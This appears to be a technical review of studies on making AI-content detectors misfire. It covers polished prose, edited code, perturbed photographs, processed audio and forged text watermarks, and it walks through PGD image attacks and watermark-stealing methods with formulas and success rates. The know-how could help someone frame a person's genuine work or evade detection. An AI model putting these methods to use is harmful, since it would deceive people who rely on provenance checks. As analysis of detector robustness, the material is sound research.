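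Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing every document before scoring it, reasoning that an attacker can't control the paraphraser's output, but this made detection worse. With Fast-DetectGPT, the AUROC on otherwise unaltered text fell from 0.95 to 0.81 because the paraphraser overwrote much of the evidence about who wrote the original. Paraphrasing lowered the human documents' average score in this trial but raised it in the main experiment, so the direction of the shift may depend on how the paraphraser is set up.

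### Light polishing

A person who wants a colleague's draft flagged as AI-written could ask a chatbot to correct it. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested how such corrections affect the results of twelve detectors. They had five models polish 300 human texts from before language models were in wide use, with instructions ranging from "extremely minor" to major changes. They discarded versions whose meaning had drifted too far from the original and ran the detectors on the rest.

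In one example, GPT-4o mainly added commas, capitalized "wednesday" and put film titles in italics. Changes described as extremely minor raised the share of texts flagged by GLTR, an early detector that uses token probabilities, from 6.83% to 40.87%. When GPT-4o was told to change only 1% of the words, GLTR flagged 26.85% of the texts.

Commercial detectors had the same problem. After extremely minor polishing by Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, ZeroGPT flagged 32.31% of the texts, Pangram 42.56% and GPTZero 64.71%. The tests used early 2025 versions of the tools, so the rates may have changed.

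Some detectors flagged heavily polished texts about as often as lightly polished ones. One RoBERTa classifier flagged 47.69% of texts with minor polishing and 51.98% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.07% of texts when the instruction was to change 1% of the words and 9.59% when it was to change 75%. A teacher can therefore infer almost nothing from such a detector's flag about how much a chatbot changed a student's essay.

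The detectors flagged polished speeches most often and abstracts of research papers least often. Their results also varied with the model that did the polishing. For extremely minor polishing, they flagged 45% of Llama-2's versions on average, but only 25% to 32% of those from the newer models. Saha and Feizi see a bias against older and smaller models, which could penalize a student for using a cheaper tool. Each model produced 1,200 versions across the four degrees of polishing, but 1,152 of GPT-4o's passed the check on meaning and only 744 of Llama-2's did. Llama-2 was evidently changing more than it should have, and the versions that passed may also contain heavier edits, which could explain part of the gap.

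Saha and Feizi chose thresholds for the highest overall accuracy, which let most detectors flag between 1% and 8% of unpolished human text. Shill and Nandi used stricter thresholds and got lower figures, with their detectors flagging between 5% (log-rank and RoBERTa) and 14% (Binoculars) of the polished human documents in DetectRL. The two studies used different polished texts, so their figures are not directly comparable, but a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate clearly flags more than 1% of human text once a chatbot has corrected it.

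Chatbots used as detectors also mistake lightly polished human writing for machine text. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), GPT-4o judged 99.2% of unpolished human articles correctly. Its accuracy fell to 95.26% after Llama-3 70B polished 10% of the text, and to 87.04% after it polished 25%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by almost half on articles polished by Llama-3 70B.

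These flags, like those on the polished letters that Du and Koga discuss, are false positives only if the reader takes them to mean that a machine wrote the piece. An attacker can trigger more types of detector by polishing a text than by adding hidden characters, and the polished text looks like an ordinary clean draft.

### Adding a machine-like passage

In the co-author attack that Sadasivan and colleagues simulated, a detector's most machine-like human passage goes in front of other human writing. The attack works on likelihood detectors because their scores are averages. If a passage of n₁ tokens has an average log-probability L₁ and the original text has n₂ tokens and an average of L₂, the combined score is roughly

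L = (n₁L₁ + n₂L₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

Suppose the original scores −3.0, the added passage scores −2.0 and the threshold is −2.6. If the two are equally long, the combined text scores −2.5 and the detector flags it. With an added passage half as long as the original, the score would be about −2.67 and the text would pass. (The formula is only approximate because the model also uses the added passage as context for what follows.)

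Sadasivan and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector caught 90% of machine-written texts, then compared the false-positive rates before and after adding the passage.

| Detector | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 31% | 99.5% |
| Log-rank | 19% | 69% |
| DetectGPT | 14.5% | 55.5% |
| RoBERTa (base) | 3.5% | 1% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 0% | 0% |

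After the addition, the likelihood detector flagged nearly every human text. Neither RoBERTa classifier flagged more than before, although the paper reports that their AUROC also fell. The large one had no false positives before the addition, so even the human passage it rated most machine-like may not have been suspicious enough to get other texts flagged.

The thresholds make the danger look somewhat greater than it is. A likelihood detector that already flags 31% of human texts is unfit for accusing anyone, and the machine text came from GPT-2, which is much weaker than current models. The result is better evidence of how averaging fails than of how often a real attacker would succeed.

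### Code

Programmers often rename variables, run automatic formatters and add comments, none of which changes what a program does. Any of these edits might make human code look AI-generated to a detector, but researchers have mostly studied them as ways to disguise AI code.

*Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection of more than a million code samples from people and 43 AI models. The collection includes many adversarial samples, but all of them are machine-generated code designed to look human-written. The study does show that some detectors often misclassify human code even without an attack. CoDet-M4, a code detector trained on an earlier collection, recognized only 38% of unaltered human code as human, and the commercial detector GPTZero recognized 53%. The larger of the two detectors that Orel and colleagues trained on their collection recognized 98%.

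The clearest evidence that edits can frame human code comes from a study about evasion. Yin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*, built an attack called MIST and applied it to human and machine-written functions in Python and Java. It has two kinds of move:

1. It can rename a variable or function. MIST hides each name in turn to see how much the detector's confidence depends on it, favors the influential names, and has a language model suggest natural replacements.
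2. It can restructure the code without changing its behavior, for instance by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop or "x += y" into "x = x + y". MIST chooses these changes so that the code's habits move closer to those of the opposite class.

MIST repeats and combines such changes, keeping the versions that most mislead the detector while staying close to the original. It needs only black-box access. Against CodeGPTSensor, the main detector in the study, a successful attack took about 50 to 60 queries on average and changed fewer than 10% of the names.

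Yin and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, but their recall, precision and accuracy figures are enough to calculate them. Let the test contain M machine-written functions and H human ones. With recall r (the share of machine functions flagged) and precision p (the share of flags that are correct), the number of false positives is F = rM(1/p − 1). The accuracy is (rM + H − F)/(M + H), which can be solved for H. For altered Python, r = 0.694, p = 0.293 and the accuracy is 0.260, so F is about 1.67M and H about 1.68M, which means the detector flagged nearly every altered human function. The same calculation gives the other rates.

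| Human functions flagged | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | about 1% | about 4% |
| Altered | nearly 100% | about 4% |
| Altered, after retraining the detector | about 4% | about 13% |

In Java the attack almost entirely helped machine-written code pass as human. It hid 93.5% of the machine-written functions and did not change the false-positive rate. Retraining CodeGPTSensor on altered examples raised its accuracy on altered Java from 33% to 94%, which the researchers present as a success. But retraining also roughly tripled the share of altered human Java functions that the detector flagged. A defense that works against evasion can therefore make false accusations more common even when overall accuracy improves.

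These rates deserve some caution. The calculation implies that the altered test sets had about 1.7 human functions for every machine one in Python and only 0.4 in Java. The original collection has equal numbers, so the altered functions may not be a representative sample. All the machine code also came from an April 2023 version of ChatGPT. Still, neither problem easily explains the size of the Python result. Renaming and restructuring can get human code flagged as machine-written if the attacker can query the detector.

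Without that kind of search, renaming may do little. *CodeVision* (Xu and Sheng, 2025) tested a detector that arranges token probabilities in a grid matching the layout of the code and reads the grid as an image. Renaming had minimal effect, as did adding print statements. Performance fell most when a conversion tool translated programs into another language, which increased both missed AI code and false positives. A human-written program could therefore be flagged as AI-generated after automatic conversion, even if the converter uses no language model.

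Reformatting and added comments are still open questions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, provide indirect evidence from a detector that scores each token by

s = log p_AI − log p_human

where the two probabilities come from copies of one model, the first tuned on machine-written code and the second on human code. The score for a file is the average over its tokens. When the researchers removed all formatting differences, the detector's AUROC fell by only 3.5 percentage points, and a classifier that saw nothing but whitespace reached an AUROC of just 0.60. Running a formatter on human code probably wouldn't change this detector's verdict very often.

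Comments matter much more. Removing them cut the share of AI-involved files that the detector caught from 47.1% to 21.4%, at a 1% false-positive rate. Scoring the comments alone gave a better AUROC than scoring the code alone. Since the file score is an average, someone could plausibly raise it by adding chatbot-style comments to a human-written program, much as adding a machine-like passage raises an essay's score. Xu and colleagues did not test this. Someone could also insert hidden characters in comments without stopping the program from running. In prose, hidden characters fool detectors that use plain likelihood scores, but those detectors are already close to guessing on code. Six of them had average AUROCs between 0.475 and 0.518 in the same study.

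A chatbot acting as a judge might be easier to mislead with tidy code. *AICD Bench* (2026), a set of tests for code detectors, instructs one such judge to consider signs including dense and uniform comments, consistent type hints, descriptive names and the marks of automatic formatters such as Black and Prettier. A careful programmer's work may have all of these. The judge must label code "Human", "AI", "Hybrid" or "Adversarial", which means code from a model trained to imitate people. There is no category for human code altered to look generated.

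None of these studies measured how often a detector flags human-written code after someone reformats it or adds comments. Claims that such edits can frame a programmer are plausible but untested.

The detector that Xu and colleagues built wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of 19,445 ordinary human-written code files as machine-written, depending on how it combined its scores. The files came from repositories created before 2022. In the worst-affected programming language, however, the error rate was about ten times the overall rate.

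That study counts a file as AI-involved if a model wrote any part of it. A malicious colleague could therefore paste a few generated lines into someone else's program, and the detector would be correct to flag the file. The original programmer would then want the detector to show which lines were generated. But it wrongly flagged 17.33% of lines in the same pre-2022 files, so it could also flag lines the programmer wrote.

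## Altered photographs, video and recordings

Most edits to text and code, apart from hidden characters, leave something a reader could notice. In a photograph, an attacker can change the brightness of thousands of pixels too slightly for anyone to see, and can calculate whether to brighten or darken each one. The calculation works equally well for hiding a generated image and for getting a genuine photograph flagged as machine-made.

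### Calculating the change

A digital photograph is a list of numbers that give the amount of red, green and blue in each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Given a photograph x and a detector's score s, the attacker looks for a change δ that will

maximize s(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The limit ε is the most that any color value can change. Researchers often set it at 8/255. Image files usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this setting allows a change of at most eight levels.

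The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α × sign(∇s(xₜ))]

The gradient ∇s lists, for each number, how fast the score would rise if that number alone increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and α sets the size of the step. Π then pulls back any number that has moved further than ε from its original value.

Take a picture with only two numbers, a = 0.50 and b = 0.40, and a detector that flags anything with a score above zero, where

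s = 40a − 30b − 8.5

The gradient is (40, −30), so the attacker should raise a and lower b. With α = 0.005 and ε = 0.01, two steps are enough.

| Step | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.500 | 0.400 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.395 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.390 | +0.20 |

A third step would exceed the limit, so Π would return the picture to (0.51, 0.39). If a generated picture had started at that point, the same steps with the signs reversed would have lowered its score to −0.50. Researchers usually write the method with a target label, "synthetic" or "real", and a loss that measures how far the detector's output is from that label. Changing the target from "real" to "synthetic" turns an evasion attack into one that induces false positives.

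The toy detector needs large weights because it has only two inputs. For a linear score, the largest shift is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which here is 0.01 × 70 = 0.7. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so an average absolute weight below 0.0005 would allow the same shift. Real detectors are not linear, so the attacker recalculates the gradient at every step.

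### Attacks with full access

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, gave an early demonstration. Their main target was a neural network trained on real images and on the output of ProGAN, an early image generator. Instead of fixing a limit, they searched for the smallest change that would work. To make a fake image pass as real, they minimized

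‖δ‖₂ + c × f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖₂ is the overall size of the change, f is the detector's "fake" score and c sets the balance between them. This worked too well to be practical. The changes were so small that rounding the numbers to save the picture as an ordinary file erased them. Carlini and Farid therefore allowed changes of exactly one level out of 255 and tried to alter as few pixels as possible.

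Altering 1% of the pixels made half of the fake images pass as real. The researchers also ran the attack in reverse, and half of the real images were classified as fake after changes to just under 7% of their pixels. They were surprised that the reverse attack was harder. They had set the threshold to allow a 5% false-positive rate, and a stricter threshold would have made it harder still. Even so, no viewer could notice that 7% of a photograph's pixels had changed by one level.

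The detector was also easier to fool than a network that recognizes objects, requiring changes roughly ten times smaller. When Carlini and Farid averaged the changes that disguised 2,000 fakes, they saw a regular pattern aligned with the 8-by-8 pixel blocks that JPEG compression uses. They suspected that the detector had partly learned a quirk of how its training images were compressed.

More recent detectors are no more robust. In *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2025) attacked six detectors using PGD with a limit of 8/255, on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images. They wanted to show the need for a different kind of test, which certifies some images as authentic and gives no verdict on the rest.

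| Detector | Fakes caught before attack | Real images flagged before attack | Real images flagged after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.1% | 2.6% | 100% |
| FreqNet | 5.3% | 0.5% | 100% |
| NPR | 8.6% | 34.7% | 100% |
| FatFormer | 0.1% | 1.3% | 100% |
| D3 | 73.6% | 5.8% | 98.9% |
| C2PClip | 5.1% | 5.1% | 99.8% |

After the attack, the first four detectors got every image wrong, real and fake. The failures on fakes mean little, because every detector except D3 was already missing more than 90% of them. UnivFD and FatFormer had each caught only one fake, so the 100% evasion rate against each is based on a single image. The results on real photographs are much more informative, because five of the six detectors rarely flagged them before the attack and flagged nearly all of them after it. A low false-positive rate on ordinary photographs therefore doesn't protect a detector against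 this attack.

### Fooling a detector the attacker has never seen

PGD needs the detector's gradient, which the makers of commercial tools keep private. A change designed using a public detector may still work on a private one, because detectors trained for the same task often pick up similar cues. Carlini and Farid tested this only on fakes. They trained a weaker detector, used it to design the changes and applied them to the fakes, and their main target's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.22.

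In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested whether changes built to fool one detector also fool others, using real and generated images together. The changes transferred well only to similar detectors. UnivFD relies on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.16 with changes built on another CLIP-based detector, but only to 0.77 with changes built on a detector of a different design.

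Attacking several detectors at once worked better. This ensemble attack averages the gradients of every available detector, which favors changes that exploit their shared weaknesses. The strongest version also resized the picture at random before each step so that the change would not depend on exact pixel positions. Mavali and colleagues also made "universal" perturbations, fixed patterns that work on many images, with one to turn fake images "real" and another to turn real images "fake". Someone with the second pattern could add it to any photograph without further calculation.

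The table gives the average AUROC of four detectors on real photographs and on images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. In every attack except the last, the attacker had no access to the detector being tested.

| Attack | No later processing | Moderate processing | Heavy processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Built on one other detector | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Universal pattern | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
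| Ensemble | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Ensemble with random resizing | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Up to 500 queries to the detector | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The processing in the last two columns imitates what happens to a picture on social media. Moderate processing shrinks it to 75% of its size and applies strong JPEG compression. Heavy processing adds blur and noise, halves the size and compresses it much further. Compression removes some of the fine detail that carries the attack, but moderate processing barely weakened the strongest attack. Heavy processing weakened it considerably but also made the detectors perform worse on unattacked pictures.

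The query attack needs only the detector's scores. It estimates the gradient by adding random noise to the picture and measuring how the score changes. It was the least effective attack on unprocessed pictures, perhaps because 500 queries are too few.

AUROC combines both kinds of error, so these figures do not show how many real photographs the detectors would flag. A smaller test of the commercial detector Hive measured this directly. Mavali and colleagues used the ensemble attack with random resizing to craft changes against their four detectors, then submitted the altered images through Hive's free website. The share of real images that Hive flagged as generated rose from 1% to 48%, while its accuracy on generated images fell only from 96% to 84%. With half the permitted change, Hive still flagged 39% of real images. The company confirmed the findings and began working with the researchers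 on improvements.

The Hive test used only about 100 real images, and the product has probably changed since. But it is the most realistic evidence that an attacker can get a genuine photograph flagged by a commercial tool without access to its workings. The result is also the opposite of Carlini and Farid's finding that real images are harder to get misclassified than generated ones. Mavali and colleagues think that the changes leave traces resembling those of a generator, which would make it easier to pass off real images as generated and harder to pass off generated images as real. Adding random noise of the same strength would help test that explanation.

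Most other work on transfer concerns evasion. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), unrelated to the text collection of the same name, is a collection of 72,000 altered images. Some are altered real photographs, but the tests on commercial detectors altered only generated images. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked detectors that pass an image through part of a generator and measure how accurately it is reconstructed. Their changes made fakes reconstruct badly, so the detectors classified them as real, and the changes transferred between detectors of this kind. Causing a false positive would require making a real photograph reconstruct unusually well, which they did not attempt. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026)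 trains a network to disguise synthetic images in a single pass, again only for evasion.

An attacker who expects compression can plan for it. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, chose each change by its average effect over many random resizings, compressions and screenshot-like distortions t:

maximize the average over t of s(t(x + δ))

Raising a detector's score can make a genuine picture look fake. Budhkar and colleagues lowered the score instead, to disguise fakes, and changed only a band across the top or bottom of the picture, where a meme might have a caption. They report that 78% of fakes then passed as real, up from 5.5%. The 88.5% accuracy they give for the same test is too high for a balanced set of images with that many misses, so the exact figure is doubtful. The method does not depend on whether the attacker raises or lowers the score.

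Defenses can reduce the damage. Mavali and colleagues rebuilt the detector UnivFD on a version of CLIP trained to give nearly the same output for a picture and its altered copy. Under the strongest attack, the original UnivFD had an AUROC of 0.00, while the rebuilt detector had 0.69 or 0.76, depending on the strength of the training. On unaltered images, the rebuilding lowered the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.88 or 0.84.

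### Video and speech

In principle, an attacker could alter a video frame by frame with the same method, but there is much less evidence for video than for photographs. Hashmi and colleagues tested three video detectors on recent real and fake clips but did not attack the detectors. The AUROCs were 0.48, 0.51 and 0.62, so two of the three were no better than guessing.

Speech detectors have been tested more directly. Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) describe in *Proteus* an automated search for weaknesses in the detector sold by their employer, Resemble AI. The search uses no gradients. It applies everyday audio effects, such as echo, background noise, MP3 compression and simulated internet calls, and looks for the sequences of two or three that change the detector's score the most. Before submitting a clip to the detector, the software checks that a speech recognizer still transcribes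 it with an error rate below 15% and that the voice remains recognizable. These checks rejected 72% of the 17,405 candidates.

The detector scores recordings from 0 for genuine to 1 for fake. Adding artificial reverberation to a genuine recording raised its score by 0.78, and then compressing it with Opus, a common format for internet calls, raised it by another 0.21, for a total of 0.99. Static followed by another kind of noise also raised a score by 0.99. Simulated room acoustics, MP3 compression and a noise-reduction filter together raised a score by 0.96.

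The 100 most effective sequences all worked on genuine speech, and none worked on fakes. Müller and colleagues suggest that the effects leave glitches like those of early speech generators, so the detector labels poor-quality audio as synthetic. The test included only four genuine clips, so the 100 results are far from independent. The company reports adding the successful sequences to its training data, applied to both genuine and fake speech, which should make these particular sequences less effective. Still, any audio editor can produce these effects, and a recording made in an echoing room and sent over a poor connection could pick up something similar by accident.

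Earlier audio research mostly studied the opposite attack, making fake speech pass as genuine. *DeePen* (2025), a forerunner of *Proteus*, used slight alterations to get fake speech past commercial and open-source detectors. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reviews gradient attacks that disguised fake speech with imperceptible changes and transferred between detectors. Neither result shows how often the same methods would get genuine speech flagged as fake.

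Neural codecs, a newer type of compression format, can also leave traces in genuine recordings that detectors associate with generation. A neural codec uses one network to compress speech and another to rebuild it, and many speech generators use the same kind of network to produce their sound. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) measured the effect separately on genuine and fake speech. The detectors failed mainly on genuine speech when the codec was designed to reproduce the sound itself, but failed relatively more often on fakes with X-Codec, which is oriented more towards meaning.

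Some training methods make this worse by using codec-processed speech as a stand-in for fake speech. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) argues that compression should not change whether a clip is labelled genuine or fake. It trains a detector on pairs of clips, each an original and its compressed copy with the same label, so the codec's traces no longer help distinguish genuine speech from fake.

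### Ordinary processing of photographs

JPEG AI, an international standard since February 2025, compresses photographs with a neural network. Its decoder expands a compact description of the image into a full picture, as many image generators do, and leaves similar regular patterns. In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) compressed real photographs with JPEG AI and ran nine detectors on the results. The averages below are calculated from their figures for each detector. Fewer bits per pixel mean stronger compression.

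| Version of the real photographs | Average share flagged | Range across detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11% | 0–30% |
| JPEG AI, 1 bit per pixel | 28% | 0–97% |
| JPEG AI, 0.5 bits | 39% | 2–98% |
| JPEG AI, 0.25 bits | 56% | 6–99% |
| JPEG AI, 0.12 bits | 72% | 16–99% |
| Ordinary JPEG, quality 65 | 7% | 0–28% |

At JPEG AI's strongest setting, one detector flagged 97% of real photographs as machine-made, up from almost none. The pictures had lost some fine detail but still scored well on standard measures of visual quality. An attacker could get this result by saving a photograph in the JPEG AI format, without knowing anything about the detector. JPEG AI also caused tools that locate edits in a picture to highlight areas that no one had edited.

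Ordinary JPEG compression, by contrast, left the false-positive rate about the same or lower for most detectors and made them miss more fakes. One detector that had missed 2% of generated images missed all of them after compression at quality 65. ZeroGPT's chief executive named compression as a cause of false positives, and these tests suggest that this depends heavily on the type of compression.

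Cannas and colleagues retrained one detector with JPEG AI versions of a fifth of its training images. Its false-positive rate fell from 96% to 65% at the strongest compression setting, and from 61% to 25% at 0.5 bits per pixel. These rates are still far too high to justify accusing a photographer.

A phone's own processing may cause similar errors. Many phones now merge several exposures and use neural networks to remove noise and blur. *Deepfakes* (2025), a position paper, found that most detectors were much less accurate on unprocessed iPhone files than on the shrunken, compressed web images common in research. The two sets of images differ in size and compression as well as camera, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the phone's processing.

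von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, ran a larger test with twelve detectors, eleven of them on 9,115 real phone photographs. With thresholds set on older generated images, several detectors flagged 11% or fewer of the photographs. With thresholds set on modern ones, the same detectors flagged between 17% and 91%. But the thresholds explain much of this. The researchers set each one where the detector would flag real images as often as it missed fakes, and none of the detectors had an AUROC above 0.624 on the modern images. For a detector that weak, such a threshold flags roughly 40% or more of the real images in the collection used to set it. The rate on other photographs can be higher or lower. UnivFD's rate of 39.1% on phone photographs is therefore no sign that phones were the problem, although the highest rates do suggest that some detectors found these pictures especially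 confusing.

The collection is also weak evidence about current phones, because only 212 of its 935,399 photographs came from models released in 2021 or later. The most common model was the iPhone 6, which has no neural processing. Phone enhancement could plausibly cause false positives, but this test can't show whether it does. None of these studies measured how often detectors flag a photograph after someone runs an AI denoiser or upscaler on it.

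Some phone processing changes what a photograph shows as well as cleaning it up. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) describes zoom features that invent detail the lens could not capture, such as the characters on a distant license plate, and face enhancement that can subtly change a person's appearance. A photograph with an invented plate number still shows a real car on a real street, so a detector would be wrong to label the whole picture synthetic. But anyone relying on the plate number would need to know that it was invented.

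## Forged watermarks

A watermark detector checks for one deliberate signal, so blurring a photograph or simplifying an essay will not normally trigger it. The attacker has to add the signal, which is called watermark forgery, or "spoofing" in the narrower sense. The opposite attack, removal, strips the watermark from machine-made content.

Forging a watermark harms the author of a genuine text or the company whose watermark it carries, while removing one deceives whoever relies on the detector. Both attacks depend on knowing which words carry the watermark, because an attacker who has worked this out can add more of those words or take them out.

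A forged watermark is also harder to dismiss than a flag from a style detector, because chance matches are so rare.

### The green-list watermark

Most research on forging text watermarks concerns a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Before the model chooses each token, the software combines a secret key with one or more of the preceding tokens and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token, which makes those tokens more likely. The lists change with the preceding tokens and look random to anyone without the key.

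If green and red tokens would otherwise be equally likely, setting δ to 2 raises the chance of a green token to about 88%. The watermark has almost no effect where only one word fits, because a small bonus can't make the alternatives likely.

The detector has the key, so it can rebuild each list and count the green tokens. It compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (G − γL) / √(Lγ(1 − γ))

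Here G is the number of green tokens, L is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A typical threshold is z = 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000.

If a watermark makes half the vocabulary green, about 100 tokens in a 200-token essay will be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07. To exceed z = 4, the essay must contain at least 129 green tokens, so a forger must turn about 29 red tokens green, or roughly one token in seven. Longer texts require more changes, but to a smaller share of the tokens. For a text of L tokens, the forger needs about 2√L extra green tokens, which is 57 for an 800-token essay, or 7%.

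Editing is harder than this count suggests, because each token also helps determine the lists for the tokens after it. If the lists depend only on the previous token, replacing one word gives the next word a new color at random. A forger who knows the lists can look for a synonym that makes both words green, and about a quarter of the candidates will. If the lists depend on the previous three tokens, each replacement affects four tokens, and only one candidate in 16 makes all four green.

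### Estimating the hidden rule

Without the key, an attacker has to infer the lists from the model's output. If "garden" follows "the" more often in the watermarked model's writing than in ordinary text, it is probably on the green list for "the".

Sadasivan and colleagues showed in 2023 that a human writer could forge a watermark. They queried a small watermarked model, OPT-1.3B, one million times and counted which of 181 common English words followed which to estimate the watermark's green lists. They then built a tool that showed the writer these lists. The detector's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 1.3%, meaning the forged human texts almost always carried a stronger mark than the real machine text. But the writer had to compose new sentences using lists for only 181 words, so the method was of little use for marking someone else's essay.

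Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, found that approach unsuitable for chatbots and developed an automatic one. Their main target was SelfHash, a version of the green-list watermark that uses the three preceding tokens and the new token itself. Earlier researchers had considered it safe from forgery. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker collects 30,000 responses from the watermarked model, and gives the same prompts to an unmarked model for comparison.
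2. For each token and context, the attacker compares how often the token appears in the two sets.
3. A second language model writes the forged text, with a bonus for tokens that appeared more often in the watermarked set.

The score for a token is

s = ½ × min(p_w / p_b, 2) if p_w ≥ p_b, and 0 otherwise

where p_w and p_b are the token's frequencies after that context in the watermarked and unmarked responses. A token that follows a context 3% of the time in watermarked text and 2% of the time in unmarked text gets a score of 0.75. The cap at 2 limits the influence of rare tokens with extreme ratios.

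Most contexts are rare, which makes the attack difficult. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows a trillion different three-token contexts, and 30,000 responses cover only a tiny fraction of them. SelfHash converts each token to a number and uses the smallest one, so a single token often determines the list. This weakness let Jovanović and colleagues fill many gaps with statistics about single tokens. When they left those statistics out, the success rate fell from around 80% to below 50%.

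A forgery counted as successful only if the detector flagged it at a 0.1% false-positive rate and GPT-4 rated its quality at least 6.5 out of 10. The attacker never used the detector, and the queries would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices. The attack worked equally well on harmful text, even though the attacker had learned the watermark from harmless answers. When the attacker used a paraphrasing model to rewrite existing unmarked text, at least 74% of the results were successful forgeries.

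### Attacks from 2026

Newer attacks need less material or succeed more often, though rarely both. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the fact that the attacker doesn't know which of the preceding tokens affect the lists. With three preceding tokens, there are eight possible combinations, from none to all three. The attack builds a separate estimate for each combination and chooses among the estimates for every new token.

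De-Mark, a 2024 attack, sends chosen prompts to the watermarked model to find which tokens the model favors. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which a provider may not reveal. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared De-Mark with other attacks under the same rules.

Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *RLSpoofer*, do not estimate the lists at all. They have the watermarked model paraphrase 100 unmarked texts, then use the 100 pairs to train a small model to paraphrase in a similar way. During training, a reference model computes the probability of each token twice, once after reading the unmarked text and once after reading the marked paraphrase. The reward for choosing a token is

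r = c × log(p_marked / p_unmarked)

where c is 1 minus the probability of the most likely token. If one word has a probability of 0.95, c is 0.05 and the training gives little reward for choosing anything else. If the most likely word has a probability of only 0.3, c is 0.7, so the model learns to concentrate its changes where several words would fit. A separate reward preserves the meaning. Training a model with four billion parameters took about an hour and a half on four graphics processors.

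The table gives results on green-list watermarks.

| Attack | What the attacker collects | Forgeries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Jovanović and colleagues | 30,000 responses | 80–87% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 responses | 36–48% |
| De-Mark, tested by Li and colleagues | Answers to chosen prompts, with token probabilities | 98–100%, or 47–64% with a quality check |
| Huang and colleagues | 100 pairs of texts | 52–58% |

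These figures are not a fair ranking of the attacks, because the studies used different models, watermark versions and definitions of success. When Zhang and colleagues ran the 2024 attack themselves, the detector flagged only 6% to 19% of its forgeries, even at a more lenient 1% false-positive rate. They gave the attack a third as many responses, but Jovanović and colleagues had found 10,000 queries almost as effective as 30,000. Something else in the set-up must explain much of the gap, so an attacker facing an unfamiliar model should not expect to match the published rates.

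About a third to a half of De-Mark's forgeries were detected as watermarked but failed an automatic check of text quality. Whether these count as successes depends on the forger's goal. Clumsy prose might not matter to someone trying to make a company look careless, but it would matter to someone trying to frame a student.

The green-list results also provide little evidence about the watermarks now in use. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on SynthID's text watermark, the forgeries averaged a detector score of 0.505. Real watermarked text averaged 0.584, and unmarked text should score about 0.5, so the attack barely reproduced the signal.

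Huang and colleagues report more success against PF, another watermark designed to leave the average probability of each word unchanged. Their four-billion-parameter model forged it in 62% of cases, while the best of three other attacks succeeded in 6% with the same model. This result looks fragile, because the success rate fell to about 21% when they trained on 50 pairs instead of 100, and to about 25% when they trained on 200. They suggest that extra data makes PF's signal harder to capture, but the erratic pattern could also mean that the 62% was partly luck.

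A model trained only on a green-list variant called SWEET forged PF 47% of the time, while one trained on PF forged SWEET only 0.25% of the time. A model can't learn a secret key from text that doesn't contain it, so the two schemes may have shared some secret settings in these tests, or the PF detector may have reacted to some other feature of the rewritten text. Either explanation would make the attack less useful against a real provider with its own key.

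The larger problem with applying these results to accusations against people is that another language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the source texts, which the paper calls "human-like". The attack might work equally well on human writing, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

### The trade-off between forgery and removal

Green-list watermarks that survive edits tend to be easier to forge, because both properties depend on how many preceding tokens determine the lists. Using more tokens creates more lists, which makes the rule harder for a forger to learn. But each edit can then change the colors of more tokens, so ordinary rewriting removes the watermark more easily.

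In tests by Jovanović and colleagues, the watermark that was harder to remove was also easier to forge. The SUM variant uses all three preceding tokens to choose each list of favored tokens, while SelfHash often depends on just one. An ordinary paraphraser removed the mark from 71% to 92% of texts with SUM, but from 3% or fewer with SelfHash. Forgery succeeded 54% to 77% of the time against SUM and 81% to 87% against SelfHash.

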